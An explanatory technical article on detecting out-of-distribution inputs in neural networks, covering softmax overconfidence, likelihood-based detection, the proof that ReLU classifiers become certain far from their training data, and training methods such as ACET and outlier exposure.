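# Confident predictions far from the training data in neural networks

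## Confidence and likelihood as signs that an input is new

Out-of-distribution detection is the problem of recognizing that an input to a trained model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Suppose an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, was trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, cars, birds and cats. If it is then given a photograph of a house number, it has no output for "none of these". It computes ten probabilities that sum to one and answers with the most probable class, which might be "truck". The question is whether an operator could tell from that probability, or from some other number a network can compute, that the picture did not belong.

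Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from elsewhere are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Machine learning commonly assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Ordinary accuracy tests satisfy this assumption because researchers hold back part of one collection for testing. A model used in a hospital or on a road may receive inputs from a different distribution.

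Much of the evidence comes from six public image collections. Researchers usually train a model on one of them and test it on another.

| Collection | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, grayscale, 28 × 28 pixels |
| FashionMNIST | Grayscale images of clothing, shoes and bags, also 28 × 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training and 10,000 test color photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32 × 32 |
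| SVHN | Color photographs of the digits in house numbers, 32 × 32 |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces |
| ImageNet | About 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes |

### How a classifier arrives at its confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

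p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Say a classifier gives the classes cat, dog and truck logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The largest, 67%, is the classifier's confidence. Confidence cannot fall below a third with three classes, or below 10% with ten.

Confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 67% as 2, 1 and 0, so an input that scores poorly for every class can get the same confidence as one that scores well for all of them. Tripling the logits to 6, 3 and 0 keeps their order but widens the differences, which raises confidence to 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many overconfident predictions to the fast-growing exponential,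 because small additions to the logits shift the output a lot and the output is rarely spread evenly over the classes. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

Even a perfect classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input, because a class probability assumes that the input belongs to one of the known classes. Suppose a single measurement separates two equally common classes, A and B. Its values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered on −1 for class A and on +1 for class B. At the value 10, the exact probability of class B is 1 / (1 + exp(−20)), or about 99.9999998%, even though neither class would produce a 10 in practice. That probability is correct if the measurement came from A or B, but it doesn't measure how unusual a value of 10 is.

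### What a likelihood measures

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, with or without labels. Many such models can compute the density they assign to a given input, called its likelihood, which offers a direct way to judge how unusual the input is. In the example with two bell curves, the overall density is about 0.23 at the value 1 and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at the value 10, so a threshold on density would flag the input at 10, which the class probability missed.

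Unlike a probability, a probability density can exceed 1. A measurement spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, for example, has a density of 10 throughout that range. Density also depends on units, so the same set of lengths has a density a hundred times smaller in centimeters than in meters. Integrating the density over a region gives the probability that an input falls in that region. Low density at an input, such as a photograph, therefore means that inputs in a small neighborhood around it are rare relative to the neighborhood's size.

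Pixel values in digital images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a continuous model can drive its density up without limit by putting ever narrower spikes on those values. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain the standard fix of adding uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The average log-density then cannot exceed the average log-probability that a matching discrete model gives to the original images. The negative of that log-probability, in base 2, is the average number of bits an ideal compression scheme built on the discrete model would need to store an image without loss.

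Researchers usually divide an image's negative log-likelihood, measured in bits, by the number of values in the image and report bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values (*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2016). A model that treats all 256 pixel values as equally likely scores 8 bits per dimension. A model that scores 3.5 could be used to compress the image to 10,752 bits instead of 24,576. The division makes large differences in likelihood look small. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by one bit per dimension, their likelihoods differ by a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or roughly 10⁹²⁵.

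A model can also assign high average likelihood to familiar images while placing most of its probability elsewhere. Theis and colleagues describe a mixture that draws from a good image model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. Its log-likelihood on real images is still at most log 100 (about 4.61 nats) lower than that of the good model alone, which for a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.002 bits per dimension.

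### Scoring a detector

Confidence and likelihood both give each input a number, and a detector flags inputs whose number falls below a threshold. Two measures of how well this works are the most widely used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, lists both among the usual metrics, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses them.

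AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It is the share of new inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so a lower value is better.

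Suppose ten familiar images score 0.99, nine score 0.90 and one scores 0.50, while five new images score 0.95, 0.92, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. Of the 100 possible pairs of a familiar and a new image, the familiar image scores higher in 50 + 27 + 1 = 78, so AUROC is 0.78. A threshold of 0.90 accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar images (95%) and two of the five new ones, so FPR@95 is 40%.

The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used plain softmax confidence to separate CIFAR-10 from small crops of ImageNet pictures. The AUROC was 0.953, which suggests the problem is close to solved, but the FPR@95 was 34.7%, meaning that about a third of the ImageNet crops were accepted as familiar.

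### The hope that new inputs get low confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the confidence threshold as a baseline, the simple method that later ones should have to beat. They conceded that softmax probabilities are misleading when read at face value. Their claim was comparative: new inputs tend to get *lower* confidence than familiar ones, even when both are high, and a detector needs only the ordering. They tried it on images, text and speech. Some of the results:

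| Training data | New inputs | Average confidence on new inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random (Gaussian) noise | 77% | 0.97 |
| MNIST | Characters from typefaces | 92% | 0.85 |
| MNIST | Random (Gaussian) noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Newspaper sentences | Tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| Newspaper sentences | Blog posts | 93% | 0.61 |

The MNIST noise row shows how confidence can separate new inputs from familiar ones even when it is high on both. Confidence averages 91% on pure noise, but it is usually higher still on genuine digits, and the detector ranks a digit above a noise image nine times out of ten. The last two rows come from a network that labels each word with its part of speech. There, the detector does barely better than chance on blog posts, which read much like newspaper prose.

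Confidence does not always separate new inputs from familiar ones well. When Liang and colleagues applied the confidence baseline to a network trained on CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, AUROC against Gaussian noise was 0.818. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 95.4% of the noise images. Low confidence can also mean that the classifier has gotten a familiar image wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to find such errors on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.93. This is useful to an operator who wants to catch unreliable answers of any sort, but a low score alone does not show whether the input is a blurry picture of a familiar class, such as a cat, or something new, such as a house number.

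### Images built to fool a classifier

Two years before the baseline, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that a classifier's high confidence can be misleading. They evolved images by mutating them at random and keeping, for each class, the one the classifier had labeled with the highest confidence so far. With a network trained on MNIST, fewer than 50 generations produced images that looked like television static but that the network labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

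High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. Mutating pixels independently for 20,000 generations gave a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes ended up with an image at 99% or more. With an encoding that favors symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, close to what natural photographs receive. Some of these images contained a feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", but people could not recognize them without the label.

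Nguyen and colleagues retrained the network with the fooling images as an extra class, then evolved new fooling images against the retrained network. Fifteen rounds of this made no difference on MNIST, but on ImageNet a single round cut the median confidence on fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

These images came from a search for high confidence, so they prove that such inputs exist but are little evidence of how often an operator would meet one. The 91% on unselected noise is less dramatic but arguably more worrying for everyday use.

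### Three problems that are easy to confuse

Overconfidence on familiar data is a failure of calibration. When a well-calibrated classifier labels 1,000 in-distribution pictures with 80% confidence, about 800 of the labels are right, but many networks get fewer right. Calibration is an average over one source of data, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on that source and still be far too confident about pictures from another. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, point out that methods that improve calibration on the original task have not also improved the detection of out-of-distribution inputs.

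An adversarial example starts as a familiar picture. An attacker alters it too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier's answer changes, in one known case from "lion" to "library". The altered picture is still very close to a real photograph of a lion.

A classifier can be highly confident about an image far from its training data, even if no attacker designed the image and it isn't close to any photograph. Nguyen and colleagues offered a geometric explanation. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more per class, and a region may be far larger than the area its training examples occupy. An image deep inside a region, far from any boundary, can therefore get high confidence while resembling nothing in the training set. Hein and colleagues later proved that in ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from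 the data in almost any direction.

### The hope that new inputs get low density

If the problem is that a classifier models only the classes, modeling the inputs as well seems a natural remedy. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. He was concerned that it was hard to show a trained network would stay reliable in routine industrial use, and he saw inputs unlike the training data as an important potential source of error. He described a quantitative measure of novelty and tested it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

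Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, describe a proposal to fit a density model to the training inputs and refuse to make a prediction for any input whose density under that model is sufficiently low. The reasoning is that the classifier probably had too few examples in that region to learn anything reliable. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this reasoning depends on strong assumptions that its users seldom state.

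Nguyen and colleagues hoped that a model of the inputs might give their fooling images low density, so that an operator could discount the classifier's confidence in them. They could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to datasets like ImageNet. Four years later, Nalisnick and colleagues had models that could handle color photographs, and found that those trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

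## The proof that ReLU classifiers become certain far from their data

Nguyen and colleagues had to evolve their fooling images over many generations. Hein and colleagues proved that, for ReLU classifiers, simply multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers drives confidence in one of the classes toward 100%. The proof depends on the kind of function a ReLU network computes and uses almost nothing about how the network was trained, so more data or longer training would not remove the effect.

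### A function made of flat pieces

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network applies an affine function, Wx + b, which computes weighted sums of the layer's inputs and adds a constant to each. It then replaces every negative result with zero. The last layer, which produces the logits, applies only the affine function.

For any given input, each hidden unit is either on, meaning that its sum is positive and passes through unchanged, or off, meaning that it outputs zero. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network is just a chain of affine functions, and such a chain collapses into a single one:

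f(x) = Vx + c

The matrix V has one row per class, and c has one constant per class. In a network with two hidden layers, V = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁, where S₁ and S₂ are diagonal matrices whose diagonal entries are 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off.

The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality (its sum is positive, or it isn't), so the region is an intersection of half-spaces. It is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns. This number can be very large, but the proof only requires it to be finite.

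Convolutional layers, residual connections and average or max pooling fit this description, and so does leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

A toy classifier with one input and two classes, A and B, shows the pieces:

logit of A = 0.2 × max(0, x − 5)

logit of B = 0.5 × max(0, 3 − x)

Its two units divide the number line into three regions. Below 3 only B's unit is on, between 3 and 5 both are off, and above 5 only A's unit is on. Above 5, A's logit exceeds B's by 0.2x − 1. Suppose all the training data lay between 0 and 10.

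### Where a ray ends up

Multiplying an input x by every positive number traces a ray from the origin. Hein and colleagues prove in Lemma 3.1 that every such ray eventually enters one region and stays there. Each region is convex, so if it contains two points on the ray, it also contains every point between them. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

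The argument also holds for rays that start away from the origin. A ray that starts at a photograph p consists of the inputs p + ax, and the fixed contribution of p adds to the constants of the first layer. This gives another ReLU network on a ray from the origin.

### From straight lines to certainty

Once the ray is in its final region, the logit of class k at the input ax is

a(v_k · x) + c_k

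where v_k is the k-th row of V. As a function of the scale a, this is a straight line with slope v_k · x. If one class has a steeper slope than all the others, its lead over each of them grows without limit. Calling that class m, its probability is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(a(v_k − v_m) · x + c_k − c_m))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every exponent heads toward minus infinity, so every term in the sum vanishes and the probability tends to 1.

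In the toy classifier, take the ray through x = 1, so that the scale a is also the input. From 5 onward the gap is 0.2a − 1:

| Scale a | Logit gap | Confidence in class A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 30 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 9 | 99.99% |

Confidence is only 73% at the edge of the training data. The line keeps rising beyond that point, even though there are no training examples there. Far out, each further 11.5 units of distance shrinks the gap between confidence and 100% by a factor of ten.

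Theorem 3.1 gives the general result. If no region's matrix V contains two identical rows, then for almost every x, the classifier's confidence at ax tends to 1 as a grows. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. A tie requires x to be perpendicular to the difference between two rows of V. Such inputs have zero volume, so a randomly drawn direction has zero probability of being one.

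The condition on the rows matters because two classes with identical rows have logits that differ by a constant however far out the input is. If those two classes also had the steepest slope, confidence would settle below 100%. The toy classifier violates the condition between 3 and 5, where both rows are zero, but the proof still applies because it only uses the region where the ray ends up. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. This is a judgment and not part of the proof, but it seems safe because the trained weights would have to coincide exactly.

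The exact class probabilities for the two bell curves in the previous section rise in the same way, with a logit gap of 2x, so even a perfect classifier can become certain far from the data.

### A classifier whose confidence falls to uniform

Not every classifier behaves like this. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which place a bump on each training point x_i. The logit of class k is a weighted sum of the bumps:

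f_k(x) = Σ w_ki exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²)

The constant γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from every training point, all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the softmax output is close to uniform.

Theorem 3.2 specifies how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let M be the largest such total. No two logits at x can then differ by more than M exp(−γr²). It follows that every one of the K class probabilities is within ε of 1/K as soon as

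r² ≥ (1/γ) log(M / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and M = 100, every probability lies between 9% and 11% when the input is at least 2.64 units from the nearest training point. This distance depends on the logarithm of M, so it stays short even when the weights are large.

Hein and colleagues write that the behavior of RBF networks was known qualitatively, though they could find no reference for it. They use it to show that low confidence far from the data is achievable. They leave a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem, which later work on bounded-confidence classifiers addressed.

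### How far noise had to be scaled

The theorem guarantees that confidence passes 99.9% at some scale but does not specify that scale. To measure it, Hein and colleagues generated images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest scaling factor, starting from 1, at which a normally trained network reached 99.9% confidence. They repeated this 10,000 times for each network, using a small convolutional network for MNIST and residual networks for the other datasets. They also projected the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence.

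| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after return to the valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Scaling up an input always made the network confident eventually, as the theorem predicts. The factors required differ by more than an order of magnitude, which the theorem does not explain, and the factor of 1.5 for MNIST hardly takes an input far from the data. Training a network to be unsure about noise usually raises the factor but does not prevent the effect.

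The right-hand column is more troubling in practice, because a camera file could contain its images. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values past the maximum, so most of the image is at full brightness once the values are clipped to the valid range. Clipping also moves the images off the ray, so the theorem no longer applies to them. The results are experimental evidence that overconfidence also occurs on valid images, at least on unusual ones like these.

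### Temperature scaling and the option to decline

Temperature scaling, a common way to lower a classifier's confidence, divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. Far from the data, this only delays the rise to certainty, because with any fixed T the logits still change linearly with scale, only more slowly. With T = 10, the toy classifier's confidence at a scale of 50 drops from 99.99% to 71%, but it is back at 99.99% by a scale of 455. With two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, so it doesn't affect AUROC.

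Liang and colleagues combined temperature scaling with a second step that nudges each input slightly in the direction that increases the network's confidence. Hein and colleagues note that this is the wrong direction for detecting inputs far from the training data.

A reject option lets a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. For any threshold below 100%, confidence eventually exceeds it along almost every ray, so the classifier answers far from the training data, where it should decline.

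Hein and colleagues conclude from this that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. That is right about thresholds on confidence, but too strong if "output" includes the logits. The gap between the top logit and the rest grows without bound along the ray, so a rule that flagged very large gaps would eventually catch the input. Softmax discards this information by mapping every large gap to a confidence just below 1.

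The same reasoning can also guarantee that a different score, the density of a network's features, will signal that an input is new if it is far enough from the training data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting the responses of single cells, restates a theorem to this effect from an earlier method called NatPN, in which a ReLU network turns the input into a list of features and a separate model assigns a density to them. By Lemma 3.1, the ray again ends up in a single region, where the features grow to infinity at a steady rate. If the rows of V are independent and the density has bounded derivatives, the density falls to zero along almost every ray.

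### What the theorem leaves open

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so images lie in a bounded box. Hein and colleagues state that Theorem 3.1 does not directly apply there. Scaling an image up brightens it, and an image with a pixel already at the maximum cannot be scaled up without leaving the box. The confidence a network reaches inside the box depends on its particular weights.

Even if inputs are not confined to a box, a limit at infinity does not constrain the confidence at any given finite distance. Confidence can rise and fall as the ray crosses the inner regions, and it is forced upward only in the final region.

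Novel inputs also rarely differ from familiar ones by being larger in magnitude, which for images means brighter. When Hein and colleagues showed grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs to their normally trained digit classifier, its confidence averaged 49% on the photographs and separated them from digits with an AUROC of 0.996. The theorem would be a poor basis for predicting that result. Some photographs still received high confidence, including one in the paper's supplement that the network labeled a "2" with 99.60% confidence.

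The activation function also matters. Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that does not produce exactly flat pieces. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, and 14 of them grew roughly linearly on both sides of that interval. Logits that grew this way would raise confidence much as ReLU logits do. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have an upper limit, leveled off instead.

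These were tiny networks with one input and no softmax. Rocha and colleagues point out that normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values, keep those values bounded. Other researchers have found that predictions on unfamiliar high-dimensional inputs often drift toward an average.

Tables of measurements are closer to the theorem's setting, because a laboratory value or a unit error can put an entry far outside its usual range. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, trained networks to predict from the first 48 hours of intensive care whether a patient would die in the hospital. They used two public patient datasets, MIMIC-IV and eICU, and treated patients from one as new to a network trained on the other. For two standard architectures trained on MIMIC-IV, softmax confidence did worse than guessing at telling new patients from familiar ones,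 because it tended to be higher for the new patients.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, did better than guessing on both collections. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit its attention mechanism, which relates the input values to one another, but they did not isolate its effect. Transformers also normally contain normalization layers, which keep internal values bounded, and this could be part of the explanation.

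### Ensembles and dropout

An obvious response is to combine several predictions. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different starting points. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network by running it several times and switching off a random set of units each time. Both methods provide scores other than confidence, and researchers hope the predictions will differ on unfamiliar inputs.

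Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied what happens to such scores when one input measurement grows without limit while the others stay put. They considered four:

- the confidence of the classifier;
- the variance of each class probability across the members, averaged over the classes;
- the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is highest when they are uniform;
- the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the members' own. It is high when the members are individually sure but disagree, and its purpose is to isolate epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more training data would reduce.

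Their theorem assumes that the matrix V has no zero entries in any member's final region. Under that condition, all four scores converge to fixed values as the measurement grows. The condition appears to be stronger than necessary, because a member's logits change at constant rates in its final region, and the softmax of such logits always converges, even if some of the rates are zero.

A prediction can settle at a fixed value without being confident. To prove that a single network becomes certain of one class, Ulmer and Cinà also assume that the column of V for the growing measurement has no duplicate entries. If two classes respond to that measurement at the same rate, the probability can stay split between them however large the measurement grows.

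The uncertainty of an ensemble far from the data depends on whether its members agree. Suppose five networks each become certain there. If all five choose class A, the entropy and the mutual information both fall to zero, and the ensemble is as confident as any single network. If three choose A and two choose B, the averaged probabilities settle at 60% and 40%, and the entropy and mutual information both settle at about 0.97 bits, which a detector could easily flag because the maximum for two classes is 1 bit.

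The theorem therefore rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but it doesn't show that ensembles must miss distant inputs. The conclusion in the paper's subtitle, that uncertainty estimation fails at "reliable OOD detection," also depends on the claim that ensemble members often agree when they shouldn't.

Ulmer and Cinà ran experiments on a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons. They found large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty for a single network, for dropout and for an ordinary ensemble. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble trained to make its members differ. They left open how the final level of uncertainty relates to the members' diversity, and whether the results extend to GELU networks and to categorical inputs, whose values cannot grow.

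### When only time grows

Most realistic inputs combine quantities that can drift far from the training data with others that cannot. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) consider networks that predict the severity of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. Years after training, the date is far outside the network's training range, but the scan is still ordinary.

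The corollary extends Theorem 3.1 to the case where some inputs grow and the others stay fixed. The fixed inputs contribute a constant to the first layer, which we can add to its biases. This leaves a smaller ReLU network whose inputs all grow, so the original theorem applies. The same argument covers networks that adapt to a patient's medical history, because the history is fixed when the network makes a prediction.

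The corollary also requires the condition on identical rows, but for the smaller network, so the rows of V must differ in the columns for the growing inputs. If a network ignores the date, V has only zeros in that column, and the passage of time doesn't change the network's confidence.

Hoffmann and Klein tested the prediction on simulated patients with ten levels of severity. They trained a network on 15 months of data and had it predict severity at dates up to about four and a half years outside that window. Accuracy fell from 78% to 14%. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, was 0.64 outside the window.

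That is severe overconfidence but not near-certainty. The calibration error is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence outside the window was at most about 14% + 64% = 78%. Hoffmann and Klein write that their data already show the limiting behavior a few years out. Average confidence had not reached that limit, though individual predictions may have.

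They also trained networks on real scans from 2005 to 2008 and tested them on later scans of people from the same study. For a network that used only the current scan and date, calibration error rose from 0.10 within the training period to 0.52 for 2016–2022 and 0.55 for 2023–2025. These later test sets have only 92 and 11 observations. The network also performed much worse at the task itself. Its macro-F1, a score that balances the three disease stages, fell from 49% to 6%. Calibration error would therefore have risen even if confidence had stayed the same, so these figures are consistent with the corollary but don't show that the growing date raised confidence. A Bayesian repair that treats the last layer's weights as uncertain reduced the two later errors to 0.38 and 0.34.

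## Training classifiers to be unsure about noise and other outliers

On bounded inputs such as images, a network's confidence depends on its particular weights, so different training might keep its confidence low on unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues tried this with an ordinary ReLU architecture by adding images of noise to the training data and penalizing confident predictions on them.

### A penalty for confidence on noise

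Ordinary training minimizes cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The new loss has a second part:

average of −log p_y(x) over training images + λ × average of log max_k p_k(z) over noise images

Here y is the correct class of the training image x, and z is a noise image. The second part is the logarithm of the network's confidence on z. With ten classes, it is 0 when the network is certain and log(1/10), or about −2.3, when all ten probabilities are equal. Minimizing it therefore pushes the probabilities toward equality. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and filled half of every batch with noise images. They call the method confidence enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA.

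Half of the noise images began as training images with their pixels shuffled, and half as pixel values drawn uniformly at random. Blurring then made neighboring pixels more alike, and rescaling restored the contrast it removed.

CEDA penalizes confidence only at the noise images it happens to sample, and a network can still be confident about an image close to one of them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training, or ACET, therefore looks for the worst case nearby. It replaces the second part of the loss with

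λ × average over noise images z of the maximum, over all u with ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ 0.3, of log max_k p_k(u)

The condition on u means that no pixel value may differ from z by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding the exact maximum would require too much computation, so ACET takes 40 small steps in directions that raise the network's confidence, then penalizes its confidence on the final image. A change of 0.3 per pixel is large, but the resulting images still look like noise.

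### Results on CIFAR-10

Hein and colleagues compared both methods with normal training. In the table, "optimized noise" is noise altered over 200 steps to raise confidence, compared with 40 steps in training.

| New inputs | Confidence, normal | Confidence, CEDA | Confidence, ACET | AUROC, normal | AUROC, CEDA | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
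| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Classroom photographs | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Optimized noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

With ACET, FPR@95 on house numbers fell from 78.3% to 11.8%. Average confidence on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 95%, and the error rate fell from 8.87% to 8.44%.

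Neither method made much difference on other photographs. But when Hein and colleagues trained on house numbers instead, ACET cut confidence on classroom photographs from 72% to 15%. They observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the new images are similar in structure to the training images. Training on noise seems to lower a network's confidence on images that look nothing like its training data, which helps little when a network trained on photographs of cats and trucks is given a photograph of something else.

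ACET needs the search because the CEDA network gave optimized noise higher confidence than a real photograph about 97% of the time (last row). ACET never trained on adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 photographs, but it lowered confidence on them from 100% to 63%. The AUROC on these examples was still 0.512, barely better than guessing.

### Why certainty returns farther out

Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment on the ACET networks, multiplying noise images by increasing factors. Confidence always reached 99.9% eventually, but the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, from 28.1 to 49.8 for SVHN, and from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST. It stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

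The theorem predicts this because it holds for almost any weights, and ACET changes only the weights. The penalty applies to images within the valid range of pixel values. It can make the slopes of the logits nearly equal beyond that range, but only exactly equal slopes would prevent certainty, and the penalty doesn't train the network to produce them.

The MNIST figure shows how small a difference in the logits' growth rates is enough for high confidence. With ten classes, 99.9% confidence requires the top logit to exceed the others by about 9.1, if the others are equal. If reaching that lead takes a scaling factor of 3 × 10¹⁵, the lead grows by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per unit of scale.

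Inputs that large are of little concern when images come from a camera. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values, the share classified with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 98.7% to zero for MNIST, but was still 50.2% for SVHN.

### Real images as outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed a similar loss at about the same time but used real data in place of noise. Their penalty on an outlier x′ is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the network's own:

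−(1/K) × Σ log p_k(x′)

Like the CEDA penalty, this penalty is lowest when all K probabilities are equal. It also grows when the probability of any class approaches zero, whereas the CEDA penalty depends only on the largest probability.

For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues took a trained classifier, continued training it for ten passes with the penalty added, and tested it on eight kinds of input it had not trained on. Average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978. At a threshold that catches 95% of these new inputs, the share of familiar images flagged by mistake fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Classification error rose slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%, but was only 4.26% for a network trained with outliers from the start.

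Outlier exposure also helped where noise had not, raising the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against CIFAR-100 from 0.879 to 0.933. The outliers and both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, and although Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures from the outliers, the shared origin may have made this test easier. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested against CIFAR-10, AUROC barely changed, from 0.754 to 0.757. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene tested against 69 other kinds, it rose only from 0.615 to 0.631.

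Artificial outliers did worse than real ones in these tests. When the outliers were images distorted with noise, the classifier quickly memorized the pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds. Images from a generative network trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary raised AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896. Adding real outliers to the same network raised it to 0.972.

The variety of the training outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that takes into account how rare new inputs are. The scores were 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%, so going from 30 to 50 classes added almost nothing. Training with about 50,000 pictures from the web collection worked nearly as well as training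 with many more.

### How much depends on the choice of outliers

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects that a classifier exposed to outliers still only chooses among its known classes. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, which contains downsized ImageNet photographs. Detection improved on most of their six test sets but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look so different from the photographs used as outliers.

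They also tested a more direct remedy, adding an extra class for "anything else". Their network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Two classes of outliers are very few, given what Hendrycks and colleagues found about variety, so this experiment shows how the method can fail but gives little evidence of how often it would fail with more varied outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues did find that adding an extra class worked less well than ordinary outlier exposure. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, calls knowing and labeling the outliers in advance "a strong but operationally demanding assumption".

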